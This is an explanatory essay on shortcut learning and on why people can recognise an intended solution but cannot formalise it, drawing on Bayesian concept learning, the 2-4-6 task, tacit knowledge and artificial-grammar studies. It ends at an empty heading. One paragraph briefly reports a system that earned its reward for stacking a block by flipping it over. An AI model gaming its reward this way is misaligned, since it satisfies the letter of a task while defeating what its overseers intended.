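# Why people know what a solution should do but cannot write it down as a formal rule

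## What is an intended solution?

In machine learning, the intended solution to a task is the rule that behaves as the person who set the task expects, including on cases unlike the examples in the training data. People usually recognise such a rule by its results. Someone shown a photograph that a program has labelled wrongly can give the right label at once. Writing the rule down exactly enough for a computer to follow is much harder, and for many tasks even good programmers fail. This is a large part of why so much software now learns from examples.

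Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network (a program with many numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the labels on the examples) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The trained network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The network had been sorting by location, whereas people typically sort by shape.

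A decision rule maps each input to an output, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it. "Star if it sits top right or bottom left, otherwise moon" is a decision rule, and so is "star if it is star-shaped". The test on pictures with the familiar layout is an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, meaning that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Researchers usually create one by holding back a random portion of their data. The test on pictures that break the layout is an o.o.d. (out-of-distribution) test, meaning that the cases differ systematically from the training examples. The location rule passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test, so it is a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the examples and passes ordinary tests but fails where the intended solution would succeed.

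Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location, so it is hard to say that the network got the task wrong. *Shortcuts*, a plainer retelling of the paper by three of its authors, published in The Gradient the same year, says that location and shape are equally valid under the training set-up and that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer either.

The design of the network matters too, though less reliably than the paper implies. A footnote in the paper states that a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. But Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that such networks can pick up location, because filters behave differently at the edge of an image. Their task was to tell whether a red block stood to the left or right of a green one, with one class always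 near the top of the picture and the other near the bottom. One standard design scored 100% on similar pictures and 0.2% on pictures with the heights swapped. A design that handled the borders differently scored 89.7% on both. A network's design can also rule out the intended solution. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, built toy images with usable shape, colour and texture, and found that some network designs could not learn to use shape at all.

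### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four sets, each inside the one before.

| Set | A rule that drops out at the next step | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Answer "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel | The training data: moons have white pixels too |
| Rules that fit the training data | Memorise the training pictures and guess on the rest | An i.i.d. test |
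| Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test | Sort by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller) | An o.o.d. test that moves or resizes the shapes |
| The intended solution | None: this is sorting by shape | |

The scheme doesn't match practice exactly. If someone mislabels a few training pictures, the intended solution will disagree with those labels, so the first cut, applied strictly, removes it. That problem needs only a small fix, but the last cut raises a bigger issue.

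Given labelled pictures, a computer can make the first two cuts on its own by counting errors. To get from i.i.d. solutions to the intended one, somebody has to decide which changes to a picture should leave its label alone. Suppose a star appears in a corner where the training pictures had only moons. If the person wanted the computer to sort by shape, the correct label is "star", and the location rule fails. But if they wanted it to sort by location (say, to check that a printer puts its marks in the right corners), the correct label is "moon", and sorting by shape is the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues partly acknowledge this by including a well-defined intended solution among their conditions for a good o.o.d. test. White noise would be out of distribution, but there would be no correct answer to score against. So somebody has to decide what the intended solution is before the test can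 be built. The taxonomy shows where that solution fits among the others but doesn't provide a way to find it.

Researchers have not settled on a mathematical definition of "shortcut". Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three: a feature that works on i.i.d. data and fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. Their own definition starts from a "ground truth label function" *Y*, which gives the correct label for every input. A feature *V* is a core feature if, for any two inputs, *V* takes the same value exactly when *Y* does. They measure shortcuts by how far a model errs towards one feature rather than another on pairs of inputs where the two features conflict. This precision lets them prove, for instance,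 that if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it. But *Y* has to include the correct answers for pictures nobody has drawn yet, so the definition assumes what the person who set the task could not write down.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still carries information about the answer during training but none during deployment. This definition has a similar dependence, because someone must know what deployment will look like to apply it. It also seems to miss the stars and moons example. Shape completely determines the label in that training set, so location adds no information and does not count as spurious. The definition suits messier data, where the legitimate feature predicts the answer imperfectly and the illegitimate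 one supplies some of the missing information.

In some robotics work, a person states the intention as an instruction in words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines a robot's intended policy as one that chooses actions based on the instruction and the task-relevant part of the camera image. A shortcut policy uses an irrelevant visual cue in place of the instruction. A person still has to say which part of the image is task-relevant.

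### The claim in two sentences

At the end of the taxonomy Geirhos and colleagues make the claim that matters most here. It has three steps:

1. People typically have "a strong intuition for what the intended solution should be capable of".
2. For complex problems, intended solutions are "mostly impossible to formalise".
3. Machine learning is therefore needed to estimate them from examples.

Geirhos and colleagues say all of this in two sentences, without argument, experiment or citation, and then discuss where shortcuts come from. Others have since relied on this claim. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a precise definition of the developer's intended function as practically impossible and cite Geirhos and colleagues in support.

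The idea is common in the field. The *Introduction* to *Dive into Deep Learning*, for example, asks the reader to imagine writing a program that detects a wake word such as "Alexa". A microphone delivers roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and the textbook admits to not knowing how to write a rule that reliably turns them into a yes or no. People can recognise the word when they hear it, though, so they can label recordings and let a learning algorithm adjust a flexible program until it agrees with the labels. The textbook contrasts this with the software behind an online shop, where programmers can think through the cases, such as a customer checking out with an empty cart, and write a rule for each.

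The contrast helps explain the hedges "complex" and "mostly" in the original claim. Many intended solutions are easy to formalise, and the toy task may have one of them. If every star has five points and every moon is a crescent, a programmer could probably get by with counting sharp corners. The task shows that several rules can fit the same examples, but it isn't evidence that the right rule is hard to write down.

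The claim also leaves out some tasks that need machine learning. The textbook's list of hard programs includes predicting tomorrow's weather, but nobody has a strong intuition about the right output for that task, and people learn it by observing the weather the next day. The three steps apply where people themselves supply the correct answers, as with wake words, photographs or the quality of an essay.

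### Verdicts and the rule behind them

Steps one and two are consistent because people can know firmly what a solution should do without being able to state a rule for it. Their intuition is about what the solution should be *capable of*, and they express it in verdicts on cases: this is a star, that is a moon, this one is still a star though somebody has shrunk it. A formal rule has to generate these verdicts, and it has to be exact enough that we can check whether a given answer satisfies it without further judgement. "Call it a star if it looks like a star" is not a formal rule, because we still have to judge what looks like a star.

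People can judge individual cases correctly without being able to state the rule they are applying. For example, listeners can recognize the wake word thousands of times but cannot tell a programmer which amplitudes identify it. Writing down many of these judgments doesn't produce the rule either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lookup table could reproduce every label in a dataset, but this would not be impressive because we care about cases outside the table.

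People can often state general conditions that the solution must meet, and a few of these are formal. For example, a computer can check that shifting the shape ten pixels to the left doesn't change the answer. But many wrong rules also meet such conditions, including a program that answers "star" to everything. Adding more conditions rules out more programs, but at some point somebody has to say what makes a star a star, and people find that much harder than recognizing one.

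In the board game Go, the rules determine exactly who has won, so a specification of success (a formal statement of what a correct result must satisfy) already exists. But nobody can write down a simple rule for choosing winning moves. A person who wants a strong Go program can still check whether it wins without any intuition about individual moves. The lack of a formal rule is a much more serious problem for a program that recognises cows, because its answers can only be checked against people's judgements about which things are cows.

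### In the eye of the beholder

Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and add that people often have clear expectations. An intended solution therefore depends on a person's purpose, and the data alone do not determine it.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunal cases from text. An audit of 5,000 three-word phrases flagged 200 as giving away the outcome, among them "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". If a lawyer wants a forecast before the hearing, a model that relies on such phrases is taking a shortcut, because text that hints at the result may not exist yet. But an archivist sorting decided cases by result could use the same phrases. Kayhan and van Gemert similarly think a network *should* use location when it really does separate the classes,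 since photographers tend to put sofas low in the frame and sky at the top.

To see how researchers draw this line in practice, Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded why each called a correlation bad. About 44% cited failure on new data, 36% cited irrelevance to the task, 28% cited harm and 18% cited the fact that a human would not use the correlation (a paper could cite several reasons). Only 4% relied on causation, which is the basis of the textbook statistical definition of "spurious". These reasons can conflict. A correlation may hold up well on new data and still be unwanted by the developer, as when a system learns that posts mentioning a minority group are more often abusive and then penalises harmless posts that mention the group.

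Human expectations are also less uniform than the toy task suggests. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) had people learn five categories of artificial figures in which both shape and one other cue indicated the category. When the other cue was a small detail, such as the colour of one segment, people kept using shape even after the researchers made the detail the better predictor. When the other cue was the colour of the whole figure, 12 of 25 participants used shape and 13 used colour. Because the participants were learning from feedback, the split does not show what they would have wanted if they had set the task. It does suggest that people consistently sort by shape only when no other cue is equally obvious.

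The intended solution does not have to be the one a person would use. Geirhos and colleagues make this point about medical and safety-critical uses, where the goal may be to do better than people do. DeepMind (2020) gives a well-known example from Go. In the second game against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move, which proved pivotal. DeepMind was delighted with that move, but less pleased when another system, which was supposed to stack a block, earned its reward by flipping the block over. People had not thought of either solution. In another posting of the same article, DeepMind concedes that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that there is no objective way to tell them apart. In practice, people judge case by case whether a surprising solution is what they wanted.

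## How do people work out the intended rule from a few examples?

People often infer the rule someone else has in mind from three or four examples, even though many other rules fit those examples equally well. The most developed explanation is Bayesian. In this account, learners find some rules more plausible than others before they see any examples, then give more weight to the rules that make the examples most likely.

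### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested this account with a guessing game that uses whole numbers up to 100. Players imagine a computer program that accepts numbers that fit a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45", and rejects the rest. They see one or more random numbers that the program accepts, then rate how likely it is to accept others.

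When the eight players had seen only the number 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted nearby numbers, but their ratings fell below 0.5 for numbers two or three steps outside the range.

The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even, so why does nobody answer "even numbers"? Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis *h*, given examples *X*, is proportional to the product of two terms:

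P(*h* | *X*) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*X* | *h*)

The prior, P(*h*), is how plausible the hypothesis was before any examples. The likelihood, P(*X* | *h*), is how probable these examples would be if *h* were the rule. If the program picks each example at random from the |*h*| numbers that *h* accepts, each number has probability 1/|*h*|, so *n* examples have likelihood (1/|*h*|)^*n*, provided *h* accepts all of them. If *h* rejects any of them, the likelihood is zero. Among hypotheses that accept all the examples, the likelihood therefore favors smaller ones over larger ones by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle.

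Here is how it works out for 16, 8, 2 and 64.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Likelihood compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 1 to 100 | 100 | 1/77,000 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/4,800 |
| Powers of two (2 to 64) | 6 | 1 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 5.1 |

If the rule were "even numbers", four random picks would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 games. Four such picks therefore favor "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1.

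But some rules narrower than the one people choose have an even higher likelihood. The likelihood of "powers of two except 32" is (6/5)^4, or about 2, times that of "powers of two", and the last rule in the table, which just lists the four examples, has a higher likelihood still. A learner who relied on likelihood alone would always end up memorising the examples. So only the prior can explain why people say "yes" to 32. They must have found "powers of two" more than twice as plausible as the version without 32 before seeing the examples, and most people would surely put the odds much higher than that. More evidence could still outweigh this prior. After twenty random picks with no 32 among them, the likelihood would be 38 times higher for the version without 32, and a sensible player would start to doubt that 32 fits the rule.

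Tenenbaum's model of the players contains 5,083 hypotheses: 33 mathematical properties (even, prime, multiples of ten and so on) and all 5,050 runs of consecutive numbers. Each group gets half of the prior probability. To rate a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that include it. With 16 as the only example, 1,360 of the runs are still possible, along with squares, even numbers and several other properties, so the ratings are graded. With 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability and the ratings are all-or-nothing. The model's predictions matched people's ratings well (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). R² was 0.74 for a version without the size principle and 0.47 for one that always picked the smallest hypothesis that fits.

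That is a good fit, though to only eight people, and the model had two free parameters. The source of its 5,083 hypotheses matters more here. They leave out almost all of the 2^100 (more than 10^30) possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, including "powers of two except 32". Tenenbaum describes such rules as "logically possible but psychologically implausible", and chose which kinds of rule to include by looking at a statistical analysis of how similar people find the digits 0 to 9. In a companion experiment, people learned made-up words from photographs of animals and other objects, and the hypotheses came from clustering their own judgements of which pictures were alike.

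The updating is exact, but it starts from a prior, which is people's own sense of which things belong together. This prior seems to be a large part of what Geirhos and colleagues mean by a strong intuition about the intended solution, and nobody has written it out in full, even for whole numbers up to 100. It also depends on what the numbers represent. If the examples are 60, 80, 10 and 30, then 47 is a poor guess for another example of a mathematical concept, but a good one if the numbers are the ages of people who enjoyed a film.

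### What children expect a name to mean

Some of the best evidence on what the prior contains comes from children learning words. Macmillan's *Shape bias*, a textbook figure based on a 1988 experiment by Landau, Smith and Jones, shows the standard task. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. Children most often choose the object with the same shape, even if its size or texture is different, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the task is visually easy because the shapes are simple and the match is exact. The child mainly needs to know that shape is more likely than colour, size or texture to determine what counts as a dax.

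This is presumably also why sorting by shape seems so obviously right in the task with stars and moons. People already expect "star" to name a shape before they see the pictures, while the network had no such bias.

Most researchers accept that the shape bias exists but disagree about its cause, according to *How children generalize novel nouns*. Some think children learn to associate names with shape because so many of the names they already know go with a particular shape. Others think children believe shape is a good sign of what kind of thing an object is. *How specific is the shape bias* supports the second view by showing that three-year-olds choose by shape even when the experimenter asks for an object of the same kind without using a new name. This doesn't seem decisive, because a child could learn the association from names and then apply it more widely.

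Experience can change the bias. Adults who know what an object is for tend to name it by its function, and Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, taught infants to do the same. Twelve 17-month-olds played with unfamiliar objects in weekly 12-minute sessions for seven weeks. The experimenter showed them, for example, two "kivs", which had different shapes and colours but could both cut Play-Doh. The experimenter then showed them a third object, with the shape of one kiv and the colour of the other, and told them it was not a kiv because it couldn't cut Play-Doh. Another twelve infants played with the same objects but heard no names and saw no demonstrations. Only the trained infants came to apply names to new objects by function.

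The samples are small, but the result suggests that people learn at least part of this prior, and that different people can learn different versions of it. A two-year-old and an adult who are shown slippers that look like rabbits may have different ideas about what else has the same name.

### Grid puzzles

Adults can also infer rules they have never seen before. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles originally made to test AI. They call their version CogARC. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer tile by tile. In one puzzle, the grey tiles gain a blue outline. In another, every connected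 group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles turns green.

ARC's design draws on the theory of core knowledge, the idea that people develop ways of thinking about objects, numbers, geometry, and agents with goals early in life. Ahn and colleagues sorted their puzzles into these categories: 31 were mainly about geometry and pattern, 20 about objects, 15 about number, and 9 about goals. Participants had up to three attempts per puzzle. The 40 people whom the researchers supervised over video solved about 90% of the puzzles, and the 220 who took part online solved about 80%.

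This shows that people readily think of rules made from such concepts. It is weaker evidence that people's prior consists of these concepts, because the puzzles use them by design and the study didn't measure core knowledge directly. A fairer test would include rules that ignore objects and symmetry, such as "recolour a tile if its row number times its column number ends in 7". People would probably do much worse on those.

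In one puzzle, where the solver had to complete a rotating pattern, 54 of the online participants got the answer right first time, while 71 gave one of three wrong answers. Each answer is a whole grid that people can fill in with ten colours, so random slips would almost never produce the same one twice. The participants must have shared expectations about how such a pattern would continue, and for more than half of these 125 people those expectations were wrong. Many of the people who were wrong drew their answer as directly as others drew the right one, with little sign of hesitation. Ahn and colleagues add that some of the shared assumptions didn't strictly fit the example grids, so ambiguity in the examples isn't the only cause of the mistakes. Some people apparently had an idea that felt right and didn't check it against every example.

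When a puzzle was hard, people thought for longer before starting to draw, and their drawings varied more from person to person. Over the two-hour session, they got faster but slightly less accurate. This would be expected if people bring their prior to the task instead of building it up as they go. But the researchers had picked puzzles whose rules overlapped little, so there was not much to carry over from one to the next, and tiredness may have hidden any improvement.

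### When a teacher picks the examples

The size principle assumes that examples are random. Someone teaching a rule usually chooses them more carefully, and a learner who knows this can infer more from them.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, compare three ways for examples to arise. In weak sampling, someone picks any object at random and says whether it fits the rule. In strong sampling, which the number game uses, someone picks at random among the objects that do fit. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks whatever will best help the learner find the rule. They describe this with two equations, where *d* stands for the examples:

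P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

In the first equation, the teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right rule. The number α sets how strong this preference is, and at zero the teacher picks at random among examples that fit. The second equation is Bayes' rule again, with the teacher's preferences as the likelihood. Each equation depends on the other's solution, so the researchers start with random examples and alternate between the two equations until the results stop changing. They don't claim that people consciously reason this way.

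In a test of the model, 73 students played a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Those who acted as teachers saw the rectangle and marked points to help someone else guess it. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in its corner regions. Nearly all the points they marked outside it were close to the edge. A learner can work out the rectangle from two points in opposite corners, but only by assuming that they are corners.

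Learners did assume this when the researchers told them that a teacher had chosen the points. They drew rectangles with the points in the corners, even though a computer had placed the points using a few preset patterns, so believing that a teacher had chosen them was enough. Students who chose their own points and asked whether each one was inside the rectangle showed no such tendency. These students also had control over the points, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the difference is in the direction that the model predicts.

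A teacher also makes it much easier to dismiss odd exceptions. Someone teaching "powers of two except 32" would surely point out that 32 doesn't count, so if they don't mention it, it probably does. A teacher who wanted a learner to sort stars from moons by shape would put some stars in every corner. If the training pictures showed stars in only some corners, a person who believed a teacher had picked them might reasonably suspect that location was the point.

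Standard learning algorithms assume that their examples are independent and identically distributed, so they ignore how a teacher chooses and orders them. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) looked at how people teach regular expressions, which are formal patterns for matching strings of text. The teachers gave their examples in clusters, so the examples were neither independent nor in an arbitrary order, and the clusters could make the pattern much easier to learn. As a proof of concept, the paper added reasoning about the teacher to an existing algorithm. This reasoning would be less useful for a large dataset that nobody compiled to teach something.

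### Two, four, six

The same expectations can mislead people badly when the rule is one they wouldn't think of. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the students had to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, Wason told them whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident" of it.

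Only six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything. The most common first answer was that the numbers go up in twos. On average, students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets of numbers, while those who were right the first time had tried eight. Only 4% of the first group's sets got a "no", compared with 21% of the second group's. One student tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103, and concluded that the numbers could "hardly have any other connection" than adding two. She announced two more wrong rules and gave up after 45 minutes.

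The initial guess, that the numbers go up in twos, was reasonable. There are 161,700 ways to choose three increasing whole numbers between 1 and 100, and the numbers go up in twos in only 96 of them. If Wason had picked an increasing set at random, the chance of getting one like 2, 4, 6 would have been about 1 in 1,700. A helpful teacher wouldn't have picked 2, 4, 6 to illustrate a rule that allows any increasing numbers. The size principle and pedagogical sampling therefore both favour the narrower rule. Wason designed the task so that people who looked only for confirmation would almost certainly go wrong.

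When a student then proposes 8, 10, 12, the answer is "yes" whether the rule is "going up in twos" or "increasing". Because the student chose the numbers, the size principle no longer applies, and both rules give the "yes" a likelihood of 1. Even a hundred such answers would not change the odds between the two rules, yet people often become quite confident after a few. In machine learning terms, "going up in twos" is a shortcut, and proposing a set such as 1, 2, 10 would expose it.

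Many psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that people test cases they expect to fit their guess, a strategy that usually works well. Whether such a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose a manufacturer thinks that television advertising is what sells its products. If any visual advertising would work, more television adverts will never reveal the mistake. If only prime-time television works, only television adverts can reveal it. If humour is what matters, either a serious television advert that fails or a funny magazine advert that succeeds could reveal it.

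People don't know in advance which situation they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that they can still work out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Suppose that a proportion *p* of all cases have the property of interest, and that the guess covers about the same proportion. A positive test is then (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to expose an error as a test of a case that should not fit. For an illness that affects 1% of people, that ratio is 99. Checking people who have the supposed risk factors will soon turn up some healthy ones, whereas finding a patient among everybody else will usually take far more checks.

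The assumption about size fails in Wason's task. Increasing sets are a minority of all sets of three numbers (about one in six), but "going up in twos" covers far fewer, and all of them lie inside the true rule, so no positive test can fail. Klayman and Ha don't suggest that people notice when this happens, and they accept that people keep using the strategy where it works badly. But they also describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which many more people found the rule after a small change. The experimenters called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of Wason's "yes" and "no". People tested cases that they expected not to be DAX even less often, but they treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests on that too.

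Wason also noticed that some students who learned that their rule was wrong announced the same rule again in other words. The student who gave up had first said that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. Her next rule was that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. These rules are equivalent, but she seems to have thought the second rule was new, and she tried three more sets "to test this theory", or for similar reasons, before announcing it. Wason linked this to earlier findings that people can use a concept accurately before they can put it into words correctly.

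## Why can people use a rule that they cannot state?

People learn many things by practice or from examples, and neither gives them a description of what they have learned. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million others but usually can't tell anyone how.

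Polanyi's explanation is that when we recognise somebody, we focus on the person and not on the features we rely on. We cannot experience some of the clues we use in seeing, such as the contraction of our eye muscles. We could examine others, but then they stop working as clues, much as pianists who concentrate on their fingers can become unable to play. Students therefore learn to identify rocks, plants and diseases in practical classes, where they look at specimens until they see for themselves what the teacher couldn't put into words.

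Polanyi also makes a stronger claim, that such knowledge cannot be stated. The example of the face doesn't support this, because it shows only that the person who recognises the face can't state the rule. Somebody else might be able to.

### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skilled people often don't need to consult a rule. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) attacks the view that acting intelligently means first considering the right rule and then following it. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing it well meant first considering another rule, that would require a third rule, and so on, and no intelligent act could ever begin.

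Applying a rule takes skill too. A weak chess player could learn from a strong one to recite every maxim and still play badly, because he wouldn't see which maxim fitted the position or how to apply it. Ryle also describes a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that as well but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and more premises of the same kind won't help.

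Intellectualists are philosophers who think that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. The best-known modern statement of their view is a 2001 paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's regress argument has to assume that people must contemplate a fact to use it, and that contemplating is an action that itself requires know-how. Intellectualists reject both assumptions. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because they know that this opens the door, without thinking about it. When a driver brakes at a red light, the thought of the light may simply occur to them, without their having to know how to produce it. Stanley adds that if using a fact always took some further skill, using a skill should too, so Ryle would face a regress of his own.

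On Stanley and Williamson's account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. One objection is that this condition seems too easy to meet. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner "that is a way in which you could swim too", and the beginner may believe it and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the beginner knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in a practical way. Critics find this answer obscure, or suspect that grasping a fact "in a practical way" just means having the know-how. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, raises a different problem, the case of Henry M., a patient with amnesia who could acquire new skills but not new facts.

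In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) accepts that people can't learn some facts from a book, because a description alone doesn't give them the necessary way of thinking about those facts. So even if a cyclist's skill is knowledge of a fact, the cyclist may be unable to write it down as a rule.

Ryle's argument shows that skilled people can act without consulting a rule, but a rule might still describe what they do. A computer needs no judgement to apply an instruction that is exact enough, so maxims that would not help a bad chess player can still make a good chess program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions largely by features that its makers had chosen by hand.

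### Learning a grammar without being able to give it

Tacit knowledge is easier to study in a laboratory when the experimenter knows the rule and the participants don't. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber used an artificial grammar, a small diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to the exit spells out a grammatical string. In Reber's diagram, a string has to start with T or V, and VXVS is grammatical but VXVV isn't. Participants typically memorise some grammatical strings without knowing that there is a grammar. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical.

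*Does complexity matter?* (Schiff and Katan, 2014) collected 56 experiments of this kind. One group of five students in Reber's original study got 73.5% right in their first session, when guessing would give 50%. Most later groups scored between 55% and 70%, a few did no better than chance, and people tended to do worse on more complex grammars. Participants generally couldn't say what the rules were, and many also seemed not to know they had learned anything. In one experiment cited in the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, ten people got 65% right on the answers they described as literal guesses.

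Reber concluded that people unconsciously abstract the grammar. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) suspected that people just remember which letters can stand next to each other. In their first experiment, 59 students studied 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes, while another 30 studied only the pairs of letters that made up those strings. The students who had seen only pairs couldn't know which letters may start a string, so the researchers set aside the test strings that began with a wrong letter. On the rest, the students who had studied whole strings got 59.3% right and those who had studied pairs got 61.0%.

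In a second experiment, everyone in the main groups studied whole strings, and the test included two kinds of ungrammatical string. Some contained a pair of letters that the grammar never produces, and others contained only legitimate pairs, with one in the wrong place. The score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings people rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so guessing would give zero. People scored 19.6 when the string contained an illegitimate pair and only 7.0 when a legitimate pair was misplaced.

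So most people had largely learned a shortcut. People can do well on the usual test by rejecting any string with an unfamiliar pair, because almost every ungrammatical string has an illegitimate pair or first letter. Perruchet and Pacteau found only one exception, VRRRM, in the list they took from earlier work. For over twenty years, psychologists had been using a test that made it hard to distinguish knowledge of the grammar from knowledge of a much simpler rule. The score of 7.0 was still better than chance, so people had also learned a little about position.

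Reber also had evidence from a 1977 experiment with Selma Lewis, in which people who had studied some of a grammar's strings solved anagrams of others. The letter-pair frequencies in their solutions correlated at 0.72 with those in the whole grammar, but at only 0.04 with those in the strings they had studied. Reber took this to mean that they had grasped the underlying structure. Perruchet and Pacteau replied that the anagrams were scrambled versions of the unseen strings, so the available letters made people more likely to form the pairs that those strings contained. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, a later paper, supports them by reporting the same pattern in people who had learned only letter pairs.

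### How much of it can people state?

If people know only letter pairs, they may be able to report much more of their knowledge than Reber thought. Perruchet and Pacteau had another 58 students study the strings and then rate all 25 possible pairs, from "sure it was absent" to "sure it was present". The researchers used the ratings to simulate someone who rejects any string containing a pair they don't recognise. On the first experiment's test, the simulation scored 18.9 and real people had scored 17.2. The match is a little less impressive because the researchers adjusted the cut-off for recognising a pair so that the simulation would reject about as many strings as people did, though this didn't guarantee that it would reject the right ones.

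Recognising a pair of letters is easier than producing a rule from nothing. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements about parts of strings were enough to account for how they classified whole strings, while the rules they freely reported were not. Much of the disagreement about whether this knowledge is conscious therefore stems from how researchers ask for it. Someone trying to write the rule down can learn more by asking about particular cases and their parts, since an open request for the rule will miss a good deal of what people know.

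Knowledge of letter pairs doesn't explain all of this learning. Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, used grammars in which letters far apart depend on each other, so knowing which chunks are familiar isn't enough to tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. People still learned to do it. When the researchers asked them to pick the string that broke the pattern, they were quite likely to pick the grammatical one, which they presumably wouldn't have done if they had consciously known which was which. So people can learn some structure that they can't report, though the early experiments were poor evidence for it.

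### Giving the wrong reasons

People who can't state their rule often state a different one. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly all the shoppers denied that it had made a difference when the researchers suggested it.

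Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they work out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. These explanations are often right, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

Later critics thought this went too far. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to if researchers ask at the time, and that many of the inaccurate reports came from asking afterwards or asking about things people had never attended to. Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings study in a 2014 review. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to prefer the latest one when it seemed at least as good as the one before, position would affect which pair they chose. But each shopper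 would still have chosen by apparent quality, so "This one seemed better made" would be an honest and fairly accurate report.

The criticism seems fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to copy the shoppers' decision rule. A program that scored stockings by the qualities the shoppers mentioned would give all four pairs the same score, so it wouldn't predict that 40% of people choose the last pair. People's explanations can leave out influences that they don't regard as reasons.

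### Asking the experts

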